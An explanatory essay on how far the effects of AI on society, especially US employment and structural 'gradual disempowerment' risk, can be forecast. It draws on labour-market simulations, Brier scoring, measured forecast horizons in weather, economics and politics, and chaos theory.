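# The limits of prediction in complex adaptive systems, and how to anticipate AI's structural risks

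## What there is to predict when AI spreads through a society

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to the whole. Economies, ecosystems and immune systems are examples. A society taking up artificial intelligence (AI) is another, because millions of people, firms and public bodies decide whether to use it, watch what the others do, and decide again. Complexity science, which studies such systems, gives several reasons why nobody can predict them exactly. But not all of these reasons apply to every question, and exact prediction is only one kind of forecast. Someone who cannot predict the exact unemployment rate in 2030 may still be able to give odds or a range for it, or say which workers will have the hardest time.

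Researchers have no standard definition of a complex system. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), places such systems between the predictable motion of a mechanical clock and the unpredictable outcome of a dice roll. How predictable a given system is depends on what one is trying to predict about it.

### A labour market as a complex adaptive system

*Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) lists four features that these systems share, and a labour market has all of them. Its members act in parallel, with employers advertising and job seekers applying at the same time. They act conditionally, on rules of the form "if this, then that". For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job applies for payroll work if there is any, and for less closely related work if there is not. They are modular, meeting new situations by recombining routines they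 already have, as a nurse does when she moves into selling medical software. Finally, they adapt by changing the rules themselves, unlike the molecules of a gas, which also interact in enormous numbers but always collide in the same way. After two years of graduates have failed to find work as junior programmers, the next year's students choose another degree.

Emergence is the appearance of properties of the whole that are hard to infer from the parts and their rules. One example is the Beveridge curve, the relation between job vacancies and unemployment. When vacancies go up, unemployment tends to go down, but for the same number of vacancies, unemployment is usually higher in a recovery than in the preceding recession. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this curve in a simulated US labour market of 464 occupations. In each step,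 employers lay off some workers and open some vacancies. Each unemployed worker then sends one application, with the odds weighted towards the occupations that people in her line of work moved to between 2010 and 2017. Each vacancy with applicants takes one of them at random, and a vacancy without applicants stays open. None of these rules specifies a national relation between vacancies and unemployment, yet the relation appears once total demand for labour rises and falls as it does over a business cycle. The model was tuned to the real curve of 2008–2018, so its good fit is not an independent test, but the simulation does show that such simple, local rules are enough to produce the curve.

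The same model shows why a list of threatened jobs is a poor guide to unemployment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used existing estimates of how easily each occupation could be computerised to shift demand from the exposed occupations to the others, keeping the total number of jobs constant. Unemployment rose from about 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% before it fell back. In a comparison run where any worker could take any job, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same estimated chance of computerisation, 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. The difference came from which jobs people could move to and who else was competing for them. Holland makes the same point more generally: adding up the behaviour of the parts does not give the behaviour of the whole, because the parts interact.

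These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out wages, keeps the list of occupations fixed, and assumes that firms will automate any job that can technically be automated. The routes between occupations are also fixed, so the model's workers react to events but never learn new ways to respond. The model therefore has emergence and feedback but very little adaptation.

Feedback occurs when an effect alters its own cause. It can damp a change, as when employers in the simulation who have more staff than they want lay people off until the gap closes. It can also reinforce a change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop it calls anticipatory disinvestment, in which people who expect AI to take over a task stop training for it and firms put the money into AI instead. The supply of skilled people then shrinks, so expecting automation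 makes it more likely. Other effects of AI increase employment. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October 2026, after cutting 4,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the gain to building data centres for AI. The same article cites economists' warnings that wider use of AI could slow hiring in 2027, so whether AI raises or lowers employment can depend on the year.

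### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Most discussion of AI's dangers concerns either misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, or accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division considers only the last step in the causal chain. Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. By their test, a cause is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same had a single person behaved differently. Similarly, an avalanche depends more on the steepness of the slope than on whatever set it off.

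AI and social structure affect each other. AI can change structure, for instance, by making capital a cheaper substitute for labour, so that workers lose their jobs without anyone having erred or meant harm. Structure also affects AI when competition shapes how people build and use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which at first seemed to have failed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

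Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three classes by where they start. Structural causes come before the AI system, as when a race between companies leads one of them to release a model it has not properly tested. Other causes lie in the technology itself, such as social media algorithms that may push people towards more extreme material, though Kilian's evidence for this is largely that many people believe it. The third class is harmful feedback loops, as when rivalry between companies prompts governments to invest in AI for their own security, and the investment heightens the rivalry. Kilian admits that sorting risks this way is a chicken-and-egg problem, since each class feeds the others, and he goes on to call for scenario mapping and simulation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an earlier essay, likewise warns that a category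 of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. This vagueness is a limited problem for forecasters. They most need to know whether a feedback loop exists and how strong it is, because that determines whether a small change dies out or grows.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, income would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen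 to voters. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more automation. All this could happen without any AI system seizing power, and while output grows.

The obvious objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that in this account and others like it, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, while conflict, organised resistance and changes of attitude hardly figure. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They answer that pressure in one institution spills over into the others and weakens resistance there. This shows how resistance could fail, but not that it would. The disagreement depends on the relative strength of reinforcing and damping loops, which neither side has measured.

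### Five kinds of statement about the future

People who disagree about whether AI's effects are predictable often have different kinds of statement in mind. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Karger and colleagues, includes several kinds. It reports the results of an early 2026 survey of, among others, 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with very good records (sample as described in Wladawsky-Berger's 2026 summary).

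A point prediction names one value or outcome at one date, such as "the US labour force participation rate will be 61% in December 2030." (The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.) Such predictions can miss even at short range. Economists expected the US to gain 86,000 jobs in November 2026, but the first official count was a loss of 6,000 (Dow Jones Newswires, *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab*, 2026).

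The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the economists gave a 14% probability to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47% to a moderate one, in which AI can, among other things, run semi-autonomous research laboratories.

According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists' range for labour force participation in 2030, if AI progress is rapid, runs from 54.7% at the tenth percentile to 62.3% at the ninetieth. The rate was 62.6% in 2025 and 61.8% in November 2026. The range therefore includes both a fall of about seven percentage points from the November rate and almost no change, so a rate of 61% in 2030 would not show whether progress had been rapid.

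That range is conditional. It applies only if progress is rapid, and it does not indicate how likely rapid progress is. The economists also predicted that, if progress is rapid, job retraining would raise participation by one percentage point. This forecast depends on two conditions, rapid progress and retraining, which makes it useful to a government choosing a policy. But nobody can directly check a conditional forecast if its condition never comes about.

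A pattern prediction describes the kind of behaviour a system will show, but not the details. The simulation of automation supports the prediction that if AI moves demand quickly from some occupations to others, unemployment will rise for some years even if the number of jobs stays the same, and it will concentrate where workers have few other occupations to move to. Xu and colleagues explain why this can work where a point prediction fails. In a system with many interactions, one can often derive the statistical law of its responses, but not the size of the response to a single shock. A pattern prediction must still rule something out, so "AI will disrupt the labour market" is too vague because it is compatible with nearly any future.

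### How to score a forecast

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probabilities of yes-or-no events. Take the stated probability p, set o to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was always certain and always wrong. Suppose a forecaster estimates, for each of four occupations, the chance that employment will fall by more than 5% in the coming year. The numbers in this example are invented.

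| Occupation | Stated probability | Large fall? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 0.7 | yes (1) | 0.09 |
| Bookkeepers | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |
| Paralegals | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |
| Translators | 0.4 | no (0) | 0.16 |

The errors add up to 0.30, so the Brier score is 0.075. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that takes no insight. If such falls happened in a quarter of past cases, the baseline gives a probability of 0.25 every time and scores 0.1875. Skill measures how much more accurate a forecast is than the baseline, and here it is 1 − 0.075/0.1875, or 0.6. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast was no more accurate than the baseline, and a negative value means it was less accurate. One bad miss can lower skill sharply. If she had given translators 0.7 instead of 0.4, her skill would have been 0.16.

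Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten should occur, and a range that claims to hold the truth 80% of the time should do so in about eight cases out of ten. Calibration differs from skill, and the example shows how. The baseline said 25% four times and one of the four events happened, so it was perfectly calibrated, with no skill at all. (Four cases are of course far too few to judge anyone's calibration by.)

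### A question with a measure and a question without one

The test case from here on is how AI will have changed employment in the United States by 2030. Answering that question requires a measure of employment. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, is steadier than the monthly count of new jobs, which statisticians keep revising. Their count for September 2026 began at 29,000, rose to 60,000 a month later and then fell to 3,000. The ratio stood at 59.3% in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026).

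The employment question is also best split into a forecast of the ratio for December 2030 and an estimate of how much of the change AI caused. Anyone will be able to check the forecast by looking up the ratio. But baby boomers are retiring and the government has cut immigration, and both affect how many people work, so estimating AI's share requires a comparison with a United States in which AI did not spread. The estimate will always rest partly on a model because nobody can observe that alternative.

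The question "How much influence will people still have over their institutions in 2030?" is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is too loosely defined to forecast. A point prediction needs a quantity, a range needs a scale, and a probability needs an event that observers can later agree did or did not happen. Without such an event, there is no outcome o to put into the Brier score, so we can't compute skill or calibration. There is also no long-run average to use as a baseline.

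Researchers have tried to measure how much influence people keep as AI spreads. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, but doesn't specify how that influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A society in which everybody has some say could score 0.6, and so could one in which a small group has nearly all the influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational" disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots, which it distinguishes from the more permanent, structural kind. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is no external reference point for many institutions, and instead propose indicators such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow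 it.

These indicators can move in opposite directions. AI could make statutes shorter and plainer while legislators leave more of the drafting to it, and a company could require a human signature on every decision even when nobody there can judge those decisions anymore. A forecaster can still predict one indicator, such as the share of new federal regulations drafted by AI, and be scored on it. But even after the count was in, people would still disagree about whether that share measured human influence.

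## Finding how far ahead a forecast still carries information

Even when a quantity is easy to measure, as the employment ratio is, forecasts of it get worse as the lead time (the time between the forecast and the event) grows. Eventually they have no skill, meaning that they are no more accurate than a simple baseline. The lead time at which this happens is called the forecast horizon. Researchers can rarely work out the horizon from theory alone, so they estimate it from records of past forecasts. It is about three weeks for the weather at a single place and less than two years for the growth of an economy. For the spread of nuclear weapons, some experts' forecasts still had skill 25 years ahead.

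### A test for the horizon

The test needs past forecasts made at several lead times, along with the actual outcomes. The first step is to choose a baseline. The long-run average suits a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, such as quarterly economic growth. The last known value is fairer for a quantity that drifts, such as an interest rate, because the average of past decades may be far from today's value and too easy to beat. The next step is to compare the average squared error of the forecasts with that of the baseline at each lead time. The horizon is the longest lead time at which the forecasts still beat the baseline by more than luck would explain.

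Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned this comparison into a formal statistical test. If the baseline is the average, its mean squared error is just the variance of the series, so

skill at lead time h = 1 − (mean squared error of forecasts at h) / (variance of the series)

This is the same formula as for skill with Brier scores. Breitung and Knüppel apply the test to forecasts one quarter ahead, then two, and so on. They stop at the first lead time where they cannot show that the forecasts beat the average, and take the previous lead time as the horizon. They also use a second test, which checks whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. It can detect information in forecasts that the first test may reject because they are consistently too high or too low.

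A simple series shows why skill fades. Suppose growth is above its average this quarter by an amount x, and each quarter keeps a share r of the last quarter's deviation and adds a new shock that nobody can foresee. After h quarters, only r^h · x of today's deviation is left, and that is the best forecast anyone can make. The rest of the deviation will come from shocks that have not happened yet. Variance goes with the square, so the forecast explains this share of the variance:

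share explained after h quarters = r^(2h)

| Share kept each quarter (r) | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 16 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

With r = 0.8, most of the information is gone within a year, while with r = 0.95, some of it lasts for four years. How long a forecast stays useful therefore depends heavily on how persistent the quantity is, and a forecaster's skill cannot recover information that the series has lost.

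By this formula the share never quite reaches zero. But a forecaster has to estimate r and the true average from limited data, which adds error. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations of such a series, the squared error was 12% below the variance one quarter ahead and 3% above it two quarters ahead. A faint signal remained at two quarters, but the average would have been a more accurate forecast.

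The test also needs a lot of data. In a simulation where the true horizon was one quarter, the better versions of the test found it in about 60% of runs with 50 forecasts to evaluate and about 80% with 100. At one forecast per quarter, 100 forecasts take 25 years to collect. When the signal at longer lead times was weak, the tests usually underestimated the horizon. Failing to find skill in a short record is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

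### Weather

Meteorologists are best placed to run such a test because they issue forecasts daily and soon learn how each one turned out. A common rule of thumb is that weather forecasts gain about a day of lead time per decade. Penn State's *Predictability limit*, an account of research led by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang, reported that daily weather in the mid-latitudes could be forecast reliably nine to ten days ahead, and that the theoretical limit was about two weeks.

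"Reliable" is a stricter standard than "better than the baseline". Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured how far ahead forecasts still beat the baseline. They used forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions and estimates probabilities from the spread of the results. Their baseline was a set of 100 stretches of actual weather from the same time of year in the previous two decades, which is roughly what someone would expect if they knew only the place and the season. Their score extends the squared error of a probability to the whole range of possible values.

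For conditions at a single grid point and a single moment, the forecasts kept a statistically significant advantage over the usual odds for the season for 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and the region. By day 20, any advantage is slight, and far too small to tell whether it will rain on a given afternoon.

Averages were predictable for longer. Each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon, which reached at least 23 days for 16-day averages (in many cases the forecasts still had skill when they ended). Buizza and Leutbecher dated each average at its midpoint, so it included earlier days that were easier to predict, which might have accounted for some of the gain. They checked for this and found that the averages were still more predictable than the single moments that went into them.

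Some large patterns last longer too. The Madden-Julian Oscillation is a large disturbance of winds and rainfall that travels through the tropics over several weeks. Buizza and Leutbecher cite work that found skill in predicting it up to about 27 days ahead in 2013, with the range having grown by about a day per year since 2004. That improvement is much faster than the rule of thumb, so a measured horizon depends on the forecasting methods of its time as well as on what they forecast.

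The form of a forecast also matters near the horizon. A single forecast that still predicts a specific state of the weather long after losing all connection with the outcome has about twice the squared error of a forecast that always predicts the average. A set of probabilities that widens towards the usual odds for the season avoids this extra error.

### Economic growth

Economic forecasters have far fewer outcomes to learn from, and their horizons are short compared with the government plans based on their forecasts. Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for seven large economies and the euro area, from 1996 to 2016. They concluded that forecasts of the main economic variables are barely informative beyond two to four quarters. For US growth from one quarter to the next, the horizon was two quarters.

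Inflation forecasts looked a little better, with a typical horizon of three quarters, but they covered the change in prices over a whole year, and economists already had data for part of that year when they made them. At longer lead times, forecasters seem to have forecast something close to the average. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at around 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the period.

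Japan is the most instructive exception. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes in value-added tax because governments usually announce these well in advance. With those periods included, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative six quarters ahead, the longest lead time they tested. The improvement came from knowing that the government had already decided to raise the tax, which has a fairly predictable effect on prices, rather than from greater skill at predicting the Japanese economy.

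In *How far ahead can we forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri studied forecasts from the same survey firm for 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004, and found that they generally had little value more than 18 months ahead. This limit is longer than Breitung and Knüppel's partly because Isiklar and Lahiri studied growth over a full calendar year, and averaging helps as it does with the weather. They also counted lead time to the end of that year, so economists make an 18-month forecast in the middle of the year before.

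The choice of baseline also affects the result. Isiklar and Lahiri's main baseline is the previous year's growth rate. Two years ahead, the economists beat it in only seven of the 18 countries according to the paper's abstract, and in only four according to its text. But at that lead time the previous year had only just begun, so no forecaster could have known its growth rate. Against baselines that were available at the time, such as average growth over ten years, the economists did better in most cases at every lead time. "No value beyond 18 months" is therefore too harsh if it means that a simple rule would have done as well.

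The Economist has a larger database of 100,000 forecasts of annual growth in 15 rich countries over two decades. Its article *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term* gives an average error of 0.4 percentage points four months before the end of the target year, 0.8 points at 12 months, and 1.3 points at 22 months. The 22-month forecasts were no more accurate than simply repeating the previous year's growth.

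For years in which the economy shrank, the average forecast at 22 months missed by 3.7 points, four times the error in other years. Some of this gap comes from picking out the worst years afterwards, since forecasts close to average growth will miss those years badly. But the forecasters were also slow to adjust to bad news. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund suggested that they hold on too long to their earlier views or keep their forecasts close to one another's. When The Economist published the article, forecasters expected the US economy to grow by about 2% in 2020, but it shrank because of a pandemic that none of their models included.

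Economists often publish forecasts that extend past the horizon, the point where they stop carrying information. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* compared estimated horizons with the lead times in a large sample of published studies, and many of the lead times were well beyond the horizons. Meteorologists generally report forecasts past the horizon only as experiments. A four-year forecast of quarterly growth is probably no more informative than the long-run average.

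### Political events over 5 to 25 years

Much of political forecasting's reputation for being hopeless at long range comes from one project, reported in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists predicted political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and had trouble beating people from other fields and simple extrapolation. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) says the project did not show that "experts are no better than chimps throwing darts", though readers often remember it that way. The project also did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because hardly any of the longer forecasts had come due.

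Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked mostly about events one to six months away. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished report on how accuracy in the project changed with lead time. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at picking the more likely of two outcomes. The "superforecasters", people with very good records in the tournament, still did well above chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that their accuracy declines slowly, but the result can't be extended to forecasts made decades ahead.

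In the 2024 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored some of the long forecasts. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 another 34 did the same. The second group also judged whether certain countries' borders would change, through secession or otherwise. Tetlock and colleagues chose these questions because the answers change slowly but do sometimes change. They aimed for questions where between 5% and 25% of the countries that were already plausible candidates would change over 25 years.

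They scored everyone with the Brier score, where lower is better. Their baseline gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the change occurred. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, so it was a demanding comparison.

| Question | Years ahead | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
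| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts' skill at 25 years, calculated from these rounded scores, was about 0.5. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that did not. The border experts did no better than the other forecasters. On borders, skill fell from about 0.33 at five years to about 0.12 at 25 years, so the 25-year forecasts still carried a little information.

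These results refute the strongest sceptical claim, that nobody can forecast politics so far ahead, but they rest on little evidence. The nuclear successes came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which counted twice because both groups judged them. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say that they posed easy questions in a calm period of history.

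Scores from a calm period can also favour complacent forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If they had been used, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. We can't tell from one run of history whether 5% was the better estimate.

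Long lead times also create an arithmetic problem. If an event has a probability f in each of T independent periods, its probability of happening at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 10% chance in every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who began with a five-year probability of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. A reader can check for this error without waiting for the outcome, by comparing a forecaster's probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years with the formula.

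### Ranges for decades ahead

Ranges can still be well calibrated after point forecasts have lost their skill. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested ranges from simple statistical models up to 50 years ahead, using long annual records from 23 mostly developed countries. For each starting year, they gave a model only the data up to that point and had it produce a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. They then counted how often the outcomes fell within the ranges.

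In the 2021 version of the study, for growth in output per person, inflation and productivity growth, several models produced ranges that contained the actual outcome close to 68% of the time in the typical country. This share varied considerably from country to country. For interest rates, most models' ranges were much too narrow. The later versions covered ten variables. Lunsford and West (2026) report reasonable calibration at 10 and 25 years if the model suits the kind of series, but Lunsford and West (2024) found no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

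This does not contradict the short horizons for growth, since a forecast can be well calibrated and still have no skill. Such a range shows how uncertain the forecast is, and its width differs greatly between variables. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary of the 2021 version, gives a range of 1% to 2% for long-run productivity growth and −1.7% to 3.7% for long-term interest rates. A pension fund could plan around the productivity range, but the interest rate range is so wide that the fund would do better to prepare for both ends of it.

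The ranges in official projections can be too narrow. For inflation and long-term interest rates, Lunsford and West's best models gave ranges wider than the gap between the US Social Security Administration's low-cost and high-cost scenarios. For growth and productivity, the models' ranges were very similar to the agency's.

### Using these records for AI

Nobody can run the horizon test on AI's effects, because no long series of forecasts and outcomes exists. Chatbots that write fluent text came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so by the end of 2026 there are 16 quarters of data. Even with 50 quarters, Breitung and Knüppel's tests often got a simple case wrong. And if the forecast were of AI's share of a change in employment, the outcome would be partly an estimate.

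Researchers could collect data faster by forecasting many things at once, such as employment in each of several hundred occupations. This is worth doing, but these forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a new AI system surprises everyone, it will affect many occupations in the same year, and hundreds of forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Muehlhauser reviewed collections of old technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964, for example, predicted that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". "High-IQ" could be read to include a chess computer or to exclude every machine that existed in 2000. Other forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them had disappeared or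 the available sources disagreed.

Even the forecasts that can be checked are hard to score. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been badly overconfident or suitably unsure. Most forecasts also lack a baseline, so an easy prediction counts as much as a difficult one. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check the results. The studies were rarely designed to show why some methods did better than others, so even if the scores were good, it would be unclear which method to copy. People who forecast AI's effects today can avoid several of these problems by stating probabilities, naming a baseline and deciding in advance who will judge the result.

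In the meantime, the best available guide is the record for similar quantities. A forecast of how many people will have jobs in a given quarter resembles a growth forecast and probably has a short horizon. A forecast of an average over several years, or of a law with a fixed starting date, should remain informative for longer. But a horizon based on past records assumes that the quantity will keep behaving as it has, and AI could change that. Suppose the share of a deviation that lasts from one quarter to the next fell from 0.95 to 0.8 because firms reorganised their work much faster. A forecast one year ahead would then explain 17% of the variance instead of 66%, and forecasters might not notice until they had been wrong for some time. Historical ranges have the same weakness, because their width is based on the size of past surprises.

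In the employment example, December 2030 is sixteen quarters after the end of 2026. That is far past the horizon for forecasting quarterly growth, so nobody can usefully predict whether a recession will be holding down the employment ratio then. A sensible starting point is the latest ratio, 59.3%, adjusted for the ageing of the population, with a range as wide as the changes over past four-year periods. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment have no track record yet, so anyone who offers a narrower range because of AI needs other evidence for it.

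## Judging how fast small errors grow

A record of past forecasts can show how far ahead they had skill, but not why that skill ran out. One possible cause is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in a system that follows fixed rules with no randomness. If chaos is the cause, measuring the present more accurately extends the forecast horizon only a little, whereas if the forecaster merely lacks data, collecting more could extend it a lot. An analyst who can't tell these cases apart may collect data that don't help, or give up on a question they could answer with better data.

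### A rule that doubles errors

The textbook example of chaos is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Biologists have used similar rules to model populations that grow quickly when small and collapse when crowded. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, and the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle.

Suppose the starting value is off by one in a million. How much the error grows in one step depends on x. Near 0.1 the step multiplies it by 3.2, and near 0.45 by only 0.4. Over many steps the typical factor is 2, and a change of variable shows why. Write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. Then

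4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles the angle, along with any error in it. After 17 doublings, one in a million has become about 0.13. Some three steps later, the forecast carries no information about x.

Mathematicians describe this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, λ, the average rate at which a very small error grows. A starting error δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀ · e^(λt) after time t, and a system with a positive λ is chaotic. For the rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. As Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues (2001), in *Predictability*, show, a forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can predict up to a time

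T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

| Starting error | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 1 in a million | 17 |
| 1 in a billion | 27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 37 |

Each thousandfold gain in accuracy buys another ten steps, however accurate the measurement was before.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this kind of growth by accident. In 1961 he restarted a weather simulation using rounded numbers from a printout, and the new run drifted away from the old one. The rounding errors grew until they dominated the result, as Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* recounts. His *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963) showed the same behaviour in a system of just three equations.

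### Why better measurement of the weather may have a limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however small the starting error. The formula for T has no such limit, since a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, but errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. These errors then spread to larger scales, from eddies to clouds to storms.

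Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and can predict storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes confines the error to smaller scales. But if errors there grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

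7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the range. Palmer chose the factor of two for illustration, but the gains add up to a finite total whenever each is a fixed fraction of the one before.

The Lyapunov exponent is a poor guide to such a system. It measures how fast an infinitely small error grows, so in turbulence it reflects the smallest and fastest eddies, as *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) explains. Errors in those eddies soon reach their maximum and stop growing. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* says the exponent "may play no role at all" for starting errors of a realistic size. A forecaster needs to know how fast errors grow at their current size and at the scale she cares about.

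To measure how fast small errors grow in weather forecasts, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran a detailed global model ten times from each of six dates. They first gave the runs starting errors as large as those in today's forecasts, then errors a tenth as large. With today's errors, the runs differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather states from the same season after 10 to 12 days. With the smaller errors, this took 14 to 15 days. Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing starting errors could extend forecasts by three to five days, and that halving today's errors would provide about two of those days.

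The results closely fit an equation for the error ε, as a share of its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here α is the ordinary exponential growth, and β is a steady supply of new error from small scales, such as thunderstorms. As long as ε is small, the time until it reaches a tolerated level Δ is about

T ≈ (1/α) × ln[(Δ + β/α) / (ε₀ + β/α)]

If β is zero, this is the earlier formula, and T grows without limit as the starting error ε₀ shrinks. If β is positive, T stays finite even when ε₀ is zero. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the starting error beyond the tenfold reduction would add perhaps only hours, or even minutes.

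This limit depends on the models being right about small scales. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found support for it in simulations and in real forecasts, but also found that the effect is intermittent. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that errors at large scales may often limit forecasts of regional weather, without errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

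### Forecasts corrected in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit more directly by asking whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast further ahead. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, traced the error back through the network, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

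Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting dates, Vonich and Hakim also adjusted the starting state over 32 days at higher numerical precision. These forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met a common standard for useful forecasts for 27.5 days.

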